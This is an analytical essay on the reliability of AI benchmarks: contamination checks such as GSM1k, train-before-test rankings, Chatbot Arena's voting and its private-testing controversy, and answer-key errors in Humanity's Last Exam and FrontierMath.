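### A secret twin for GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems. With language models the worry was contamination, meaning that the test problems might be in the training data, which would cause overfitting more directly than years of tuning. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore made a new version, GSM1k, at the data company Scale AI and reported on it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

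Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Reviewers checked the wording, and other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed these checks and a final audit. Zhang and colleagues then cut the set to 1,205 so that the answers would be about as large as in GSM8K, because models do worse with big numbers.

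They also tested whether the two sets were equally difficult. Annotators trying to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems don't seem harder. However, the timed trial had only 14 people, whose results varied by about one problem each way, so it would not detect a difference of a few per cent.

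In the revised version of the paper, the largest drop was 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues queried commercial models for this version between April and July 2024. Nearly all sizes and releases of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern less strongly. GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

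Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences well. If GSM1k were harder, two models with equal scores on GSM8K should both have scored lower on GSM1k, but often only one did. There is also some direct evidence of memorisation, because models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, though this accounted for only about a third of the variation in rank (Spearman's r² = 0.36). *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a contamination test based on a model's internal activity, notes that the gap could also come from imperfect matching between the two tests or from models that had learned GSM8K's style of question without memorising answers.

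A small gap doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can do school arithmetic whether or not they have seen the answers. Even the overfitted models could do a fair amount of it. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

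GSM1k could stay fresh only while it was secret. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it once three open models of different origins scored 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. To test companies' models, they also had to send those companies the questions, so they kept a few problems in reserve in case the rest leaked.

### Looser copies for newer models

More recent attempts to check scores this way have mostly used looser copies. AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, has new problems every year. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model scored 58.5% on problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on the 30 problems from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The model finished its reasoning on only 11 of the 2025 problems and got all of them right. Its score fell because it failed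 to finish a larger share of the problems than before, which the paper attributes to the problems being harder or less familiar. Memorisation of the older problems could still have contributed to the gap, since 11 answers are too few to rule it out, and nobody had matched the difficulty of the two sets.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) includes a test of newer systems on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These are edited tasks rather than fresh ones, so the drops show that skill on the familiar versions didn't fully carry over, without showing how much the models had memorised. (OpenAI had already described one popular coding test as "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).)

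The same paper contains much more direct evidence about GSM8K. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems with their reference answers, although none of these were in the input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 0.8%.

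ERNIE had the best average of the four across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, it came last, at 68.6%. On GSM8K its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it couldn't have scored above 19.9% because 80.1% of the questions were marked wrong as leaked. Its 17.2% means it solved about 86% of the problems it hadn't written out, compared with about 92% of those it had. It may also have memorised some of the problems it hadn't written out. Still, its fall to last place reflects how many questions leaked, and doesn't establish that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

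### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and a co-author of the theory of dynamic benchmarks, thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", as Quanta Magazine puts it in its interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts the usual complaints about gaming, bias and poor transfer to real use, but argues that they don't explain the scientific value of benchmarks. He calls rankings the primary scientific export of benchmarks because models' accuracy often changes even on a similar dataset, while their ranking usually stays the same.

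His best evidence besides the new ImageNet is *ImageNot* (2024), a study he co-wrote. Its dataset is full of noisy material from the web and deliberately differs from ImageNet in almost everything except size. The main network designs of the ImageNet years, trained from scratch on this dataset, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This goes further than the study by Recht and colleagues, which ran already trained models on a new test. If a design performs best on both datasets when trained separately on each, it is hard to argue that it did so on ImageNet by fitting that dataset's quirks.

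Years of competition on ImageNet did little measurable damage to absolute scores or rankings. Scores seem to have dropped on the new test because they had never applied to slightly different photographs. The damage to absolute scores was clearer on GSM8K, where some models had inflated scores and others didn't. Uneven inflation also changes rankings, because a contaminated model can move past a better one.

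Hardt sees this as the main threat to language-model benchmarks. ImageNet researchers all trained their models on the same images, but language-model developers each choose their own data, so a weaker model may score higher because it "crammed" for the test. He proposes giving every model the same preparation before testing it.

### Training every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied preparation that involves no leaked answers, such as practice on other multiple-choice questions. They compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practice in their reports. They modelled a benchmark score as

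α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, α is how fast scores rise after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained the most, so the lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. As a check, the researchers reproduced the effect by giving copies of older models extra task-specific training, which put the copies 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. Giving both groups the same further training removed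 almost all of the advantage.

Another experiment suggests that memorised answers don't explain much of this. ARC and HellaSwag are question sets usually scored by which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. But they had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as in MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models' advantage probably came from practice with the format.

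To test whether equal preparation makes rankings agree, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained and tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 24% of model pairs differently before training and about 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

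This evidence is impressive, but it comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The result can also depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources in turn. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16 percentage points.

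Wang and Heckel's alternative needs one solved example. The model practises first on that example, then on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded for giving the answer that most of its own attempts reach. The method is meant to address training on test questions but uses them for training itself. Even so, models did almost equally well on a half of the test that the researchers had held back. Several models specially trained for mathematics had led their common base model by an average of 27 points. With this preparation, that lead nearly vanished, though one model, trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

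### A stable ranking of what?

A new test built with the original method keeps that method's faults. For example, a thousand new BBQ questions in the same form would probably preserve both the accuracy ranking and its bias towards models that reason well. Tsipras et al. (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that noisy data collection had left ImageNet misaligned with the real task it was meant to represent. Models that are more accurate on ImageNet also haven't consistently done better on some practical datasets, such as camera-trap and satellite images.

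Equal preparation has a similar weakness. Under Desai and colleagues' validity check, tests of the same ability should agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities. After the training in Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's study, language-understanding benchmarks had an average tau of 0.75 with each other and 0.71 to 0.76 with benchmarks in other subjects. Only mathematics benchmarks agreed clearly more with each other (0.84) than with benchmarks in other subjects (0.66 to 0.77). A single underlying factor, which the researchers call model potential, explained 86% of the variation in scores. This factor may well be real and useful to know. But if a language-understanding test ranks models much as a medical test does, its rankings give little reason to think that it measures language understanding in particular.

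Potential is also the wrong thing to measure for many decisions, as the researchers acknowledge when they keep direct testing for models that are ready to use. People use the model as released, with whatever preparation it had. Outsiders also usually can't train a closed commercial model on equal terms with its rivals.

Rankings on some newer tests appear less stable than they were in the ImageNet years. Hardt himself notes that when a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top. When *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter grading to a coding benchmark, all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the third fell to eighth.

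A hospital can use a sound ranking to choose between two systems that read scans, but to decide whether either is good enough to use, it needs to know how often each one is wrong. On ImageNet, the error rate moved by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photographs the researchers picked.

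## One leaderboard as the common standard: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two chatbots at once and vote for the better answer. Its organisers use the votes to rank the chatbots. The site has no answer key and publishes no error rates. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, launched it in May 2023. It later became a separate project called LMArena and then a company, now called Arena.

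### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers, labelled Model A and Model B. After any follow-up questions, the visitor picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents people from judging a model by its reputation.

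A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports players. Each chatbot gets a rating R, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A program finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%.

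In mid-October 2026 the top two models for general text were Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 1525, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 1507, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. With an 18-point gap, Gemini should win about 53 of every 100 votes against Claude, ignoring ties, since 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 0.53. The ratings had margins of error of 9 and 8 points, so the lead was only just larger than the two margins combined.

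### Why developers followed it

When Arena launched, the usual tests were multiple-choice exams, which are a poor measure of how well a chatbot drafts a letter or explains a bug. Arena's visitors ask new, open-ended questions every day, so there is no fixed list of answers for a model to memorise. By April 2025 it had collected about 3 million votes. In LMArena (2026), a funding announcement, the company claimed more than 5 million monthly users.

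Developers watched the ranking closely. On 20 November 2024, OpenAI took first place from Google, and Google took it back the next day with another version of Gemini. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) saw this as a sign that the companies were testing several versions at once, since a new model takes more than a week to finish.

### What the critics found

Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They argued that Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, both of which had models on the leaderboard. They disclosed Cohere's submissions and said the study began in November 2024, when they noticed that a Cohere model seemed to appear in unusually few battles.

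Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, but it removed these battles from the data it published. To find these models, the researchers ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the two models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script shouldn't have affected the ratings. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and none from academic labs. Another 16 from Meta were on the leaderboard for models that read images.

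Models don't always identify themselves correctly. Some of LMArena's own experimental software identified itself as ChatGPT, and seven of the 27 Meta identifications rest on four answers or fewer. Still, LMArena did not dispute the figure in its published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

LMArena disputed that the tests were a secret privilege. It replied that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they made more of them. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues, however, said that Cohere had tested none before it launched private variants for the study. LMArena also pointed out that its policy had been public since March 2024, and LMSYS (2024) had described anonymous tests with private results.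 But in the same reply LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, so a small lab could easily have missed that this was allowed.

### Picking the luckiest of ten

Private testing allows a developer to try many variants and release only the one with the highest score. Even if all the variants are equally good, this raises the published rating.

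Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1400. Each copy gets 3,000 votes, mostly against models of similar strength. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard error of a rating is then about 347/√3,000, or 6.3 points. The ten copies might score 1390, 1394, 1396, 1398, 1399, 1401, 1402, 1404, 1406 and 1410. These scores average 1400, but the developer publishes only the highest, which overstates the model's rating by 10 points.

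For a bell curve, the largest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, which here comes to almost 10 points. The advantage grows slowly with more copies:

| Identical copies tested | Average gain from choosing the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points |
| 10 | 10 points |
| 27 | 13 points |
| 50 | 14 points |

A ten-point lead reflects a tiny difference in quality, with the higher-rated model expected to win about 51.4% of votes against the other. But it still matters on a crowded leaderboard. In the October 2026 table, ten more points would have moved the tenth model into a tie for third.

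LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For the same case, Singh and colleagues calculated just under 18, using an approximation that somewhat overestimates it. Their estimates of the gain from luck were therefore close. They publicly disagreed about a much larger simulated gain of 100 points or more. LMArena fairly objected that the critics had chosen the spread of the simulated variants arbitrarily. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

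The large gains appear only if the variants really differ. Suppose a developer tests 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the highest scorer will be rated about 47 points above the average variant, but only about 4 of those points are luck. The other 43 are real, in that new voters would also prefer this variant. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as bias. LMArena replied that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and it was right about the statistics. The complaint about fairness still holds, though, because a rival that submits only one variant can expect it to be no better than average.

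The critics also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference was within the margins of error, as LMArena replied, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that error. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

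LMArena also argued that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. If 3,000 new votes are added to the original 3,000, the ten-point excess shrinks to five. But at the time, LMArena announced a tested model's rating once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so the first published rating could still include the whole excess. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, said on his blog that he was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but one.

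### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, took second place on Arena, which helped the launch, but the public couldn't download that version. LMArena then said, in a statement that Willison quotes, that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site for separate testing. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reports that the customised model answered a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

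The ordinary version of Llama 4 ranks 25th on Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a rival ranking by human votes. This isn't directly comparable with second place on Arena, because the voters are different and most of the models above it are newer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared on Arena shortly before Llama 4, ranks third on *SEAL Showdown*.

Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the difficulty in reproducing its results to differences between cloud services, according to a brief summary in Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences might explain why the same model performed unevenly, but not why Meta submitted a different one.

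In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes a passage in which he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had said nine months earlier.

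More votes would not have corrected this ranking. Voters really did prefer the customised model.

### Who gets the data

Every battle also sends a visitor's prompt to the developers of both models. The critics estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. LMArena objected that the critics had put open models at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only "fully open-source" models, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

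The shares were uneven partly because Arena showed some models more often. GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the script collected on 28 February 2025, whereas no model from the start-up Reka ever appeared in more than 3.3% of the battles collected in a day. Both figures are extremes from small samples, and GPT-4.5 had just come out. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

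This data could help a developer prepare for the next month's votes, because some prompts recur. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against Llama rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. The copies' scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

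The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that the result is not reliable evidence of gains on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes. The paper had noted that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena's own prompts. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than the paper suggests, because a model could get much better at conversation without learning more facts for an exam. The experiment does show that Arena data is useful and gives an advantage to the companies that have the most of it.

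Unequal treatment can also distort the ratings of models that Arena no longer shows. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model's rating depends on the questions people asked before it was retired, and those questions change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was unusually good at Russian but retired early would be rated too low. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. The researchers chose the win rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't show how large the effect is on Arena.

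### What Arena changed

LMArena promised some changes in its reply and has made others since. The critics' five recommendations had mixed success:

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the scores privately and can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" |
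| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Two more rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* address the faults described above. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's rating as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. LMArena originally promised this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. If a developer wants a rating published shortly before a model's general release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if it finds that they differ, but the rules don't explain how it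 would detect a difference.

The rules are still changing. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. The current version no longer mentions this.

These changes make it much harder to repeat what Meta did with Llama 4, and they should remove most of the luck from a rating within a few weeks of release. But a developer can still test 27 variants, release the one voters like best and keep the other 26 scores private. Readers of the leaderboard cannot tell how many variants a developer tested.

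Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. The original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), thanked Google and Microsoft among its supporters. By January 2026, LMArena was selling evaluations to AI labs at an annual rate of more than $30 million, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion. These ties give outsiders a good reason to want the private scores published, though they don't show that Arena favours its customers.

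### Whether the votes measure quality

Arena could adopt all five recommendations and still rank models by something other than what users need. Singh and colleagues mostly examined how Arena collects and uses votes, and did not address whether people vote well.

Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells expert judgements, so it has an interest in showing that amateurs judge badly. The figure is also hard to interpret. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random voting would produce 50% disagreement, and sensible people often disagree when two answers are about equally good. Surge's examples support a narrower worry, that visitors who don't check the facts reward answers that look thorough. In one example, voters preferred an answer about *The Wizard of Oz* that contained an invented detail.

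Arena has corrected some faults in the votes. When it began to include votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles, it found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its own developer's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the company added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation in May 2026. This method works for a bias unrelated to the content of the answers, but it can't determine which answers were true. Arena added a separate measure for that in 2026, which extracts factual claims from answers and checks them, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* by the Iranian news agency Mehr News.

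The voters also aren't typical of chatbot users. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among them, and that one published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. Arena now runs separate leaderboards for tasks such as web development and searching the web. Since June 2026 it has also run one for agents, which scores models on their actions during long tasks as well as on users' opinions of them. A model's rank can differ greatly between leaderboards. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second in front-end web development but outside the top ten for general text.

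On the general text leaderboard, voters may no longer notice much of the difference between leading models. Claude Opus 5.5, which joined in September 2026, was three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model in the same series. With that lead, the newer model should win 50.4% of the votes between the two.

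## Errors in expert-written exams: Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Scores on an exam with an answer key don't depend on voters' tastes, but they are only as good as the key. Very few people can check the answer to a problem that takes a number theorist two days, and exam writers turned to such problems once the easier tests were saturated. Two of the best-known exams of this kind are Humanity's Last Exam, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, and FrontierMath, which covers only mathematics. Experts wrote both exams and other experts reviewed them, yet later audits found faults in a large share of the questions.

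### Keeping only what the models got wrong

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, ran Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, the company that made GSM1k. The exam's 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Each question is either short-answer or multiple-choice.

Writers first had to try their questions on several leading models. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Specialists then reviewed these, but they didn't have to verify a writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

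This procedure is unfair to the models that do the filtering, and it raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, much as label noise builds up in a dynamic benchmark.

Suppose writers produce 10,000 questions and 500 of them, or 5%, have a wrong official answer. The models answer 95% of the other 9,500 correctly, so the filter removes those and leaves 475. A model would match a wrong official answer only by making the same mistake as the writer, which almost never happens, so nearly all 500 faulty questions survive. They make up about 500 of the remaining 975 questions, or 51%.

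Bayes' rule gives the general result. If w is the share of wrong answers before filtering and r is the share of sound questions that the filter rejects, the share of wrong answers afterwards is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − r))

| Filter | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Share with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Rejects 50% of sound questions | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
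| Rejects 80% | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
| Rejects 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
| Rejects 95% twice, independently | 24 | 500 | 95% |

The last row is too pessimistic for real exams, because models tend to fail on the same questions, so a second model removes far fewer than the first. A model can also match a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question by luck. But the table does show that equally careful writers will end up with a worse exam if they have to beat stronger models.

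The same calculation can be done roughly for Humanity's Last Exam. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 that did, or 27%. Nobody knows the true starting share, and some attempts were presumably new versions of earlier ones, so this isn't an estimate of the exam's error rate. It does mean that the reviewers had much more to catch than the quality of the original submissions would suggest. Five minutes is very little time to check a graduate-level question in organic chemistry, whereas the readers who checked Adversarial NLI only had to decide whether a sentence followed from a short passage.

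### How many answers are wrong?

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it covered the 321 questions that had no images. FutureHouse used a literature-search program called Crow, together with independent experts, to compare the official answers with published research. Peer-reviewed papers supported about half of the answers and contradicted about 30%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. (The more exact figure for contradicted answers is about 29%, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.)

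The exam's team estimated lower error rates. It recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. The organisers, question writers and students then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After FutureHouse's criticism, the team also had experts separately review questions in biology, chemistry and health.

| Questions reviewed | What counted against a question | Share |
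|---|---|---|
| Sample of the whole exam, by the exam's team | Experts disagreed with the official answer | 15.4% |
| Biology, chemistry and health, by the exam's team | Experts disagreed, after several had reviewed it | about 18% |
| The same questions | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
| Chemistry and biology without images, by FutureHouse | Published research contradicted the official answer | about 29% |

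Most of the gap between 18% and 29% disappears if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty. Phan and colleagues argue that this is too strict, because a lone reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the answer. That is a fair point, but requiring several experts to agree favours the official answer whenever a question is unclear, even though an unclear question is also faulty.

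The two reviews also defined errors differently. Phan and colleagues note that some questions draw on contributors' own research experience, which a literature search may not confirm. This could explain why FutureHouse found no clear support for some answers. It explains less well the 29% that published papers contradict, although papers can be wrong and Crow may have misread some. The samples differed too, since only the exam team's included health questions.

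Even at the lowest of these estimates, 15.4%, a model that answers every question correctly will score less than 85%.

A later audit of the physics questions produced a much higher figure. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) covers 202 questions without images. A grader marked the model's answers to 98 of them as incorrect. Experts reviewed those 98 and attributed 86 to a faulty question or official answer, four to grading errors and only eight to the model. By that count, at least 43% of the 202 questions were faulty. Before the audit, the model's score was 104 out of 202, or 51%. Without the 86 faulty questions, and with credit for the four grading errors, it would be 108 out of 116, or 93%, which is close to saturation.

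This method finds faulty questions only where the model and the official answer disagree, so it would miss any where both are wrong in the same way. Experts who already know that a strong model disagrees with the key may also be too quick to side with the model, but 86 against eight is too lopsided for that to be the main explanation. The same researchers also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, an expert-written test of condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 and dropped one.

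### Several corrected editions

The organisers had expected some errors. Within weeks of the exam's first release, Scale AI announced a bounty for the first person to report each major error. The organisers also removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search, and planned a second edition, HLE-Rolling, which they would update with corrections and new questions over time.

Outsiders made their own editions of the exam. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of vetted questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a revised exam that keeps disputed questions in a separate set for others to work on. The paper cites an audit posted on Reddit and a public list of claimed errors, so some of the criticism came from volunteers.

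Wrong official answers also distort measurements of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each answer and is right 90% of the time, but a fifth of the official answers are wrong, the grader will mark only about 72% of its answers correct and the model will look overconfident. Training the model to correct this apparent overconfidence would make its stated confidence less accurate.

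The corrected editions are better tests than the original. But a score on "Humanity's Last Exam" can now come from any of several sets of questions, and results on different editions can't be compared directly. The original is still the best-known version, and a paper on it appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tried to prevent contamination of its FrontierMath benchmark by keeping the problems secret. It announced the benchmark in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Most take a specialist hours or days to solve. A program can check the answers, which are usually large numbers or complicated expressions that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. None of the six models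 that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

On 20 December OpenAI presented a model, o3, that had scored slightly over 25%. Epoch revealed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor for Epoch then complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email. According to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch would hold the questions and answers.

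Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold.
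- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.
- Nothing in the agreement had stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

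The last point makes Besiroglu's explanation incomplete, since Epoch could have warned its contributors without naming OpenAI. The withheld set was also a weaker safeguard than it first seemed. Besiroglu had described it as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch later stated that OpenAI would get those 50 problems without the solutions. Epoch was still finalising the set at that point, a month after o3's result.

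The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. None of these sources contains evidence that it broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model, as developers did with Chatbot Arena.

Epoch later published some evidence about this. By the time it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set, which Epoch calls Tiers 1–3. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a smaller set at research level, along with their solutions. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch compared the model's scores on the two kinds of problem:

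| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the left column should be higher in both rows. It is higher in one and lower in the other, and neither difference is statistically significant, so a very large advantage is unlikely. But with only 53 withheld problems in Tiers 1–3, the ten-point difference there has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also doesn't show how OpenAI had used the problems with o3 more than a year earlier.

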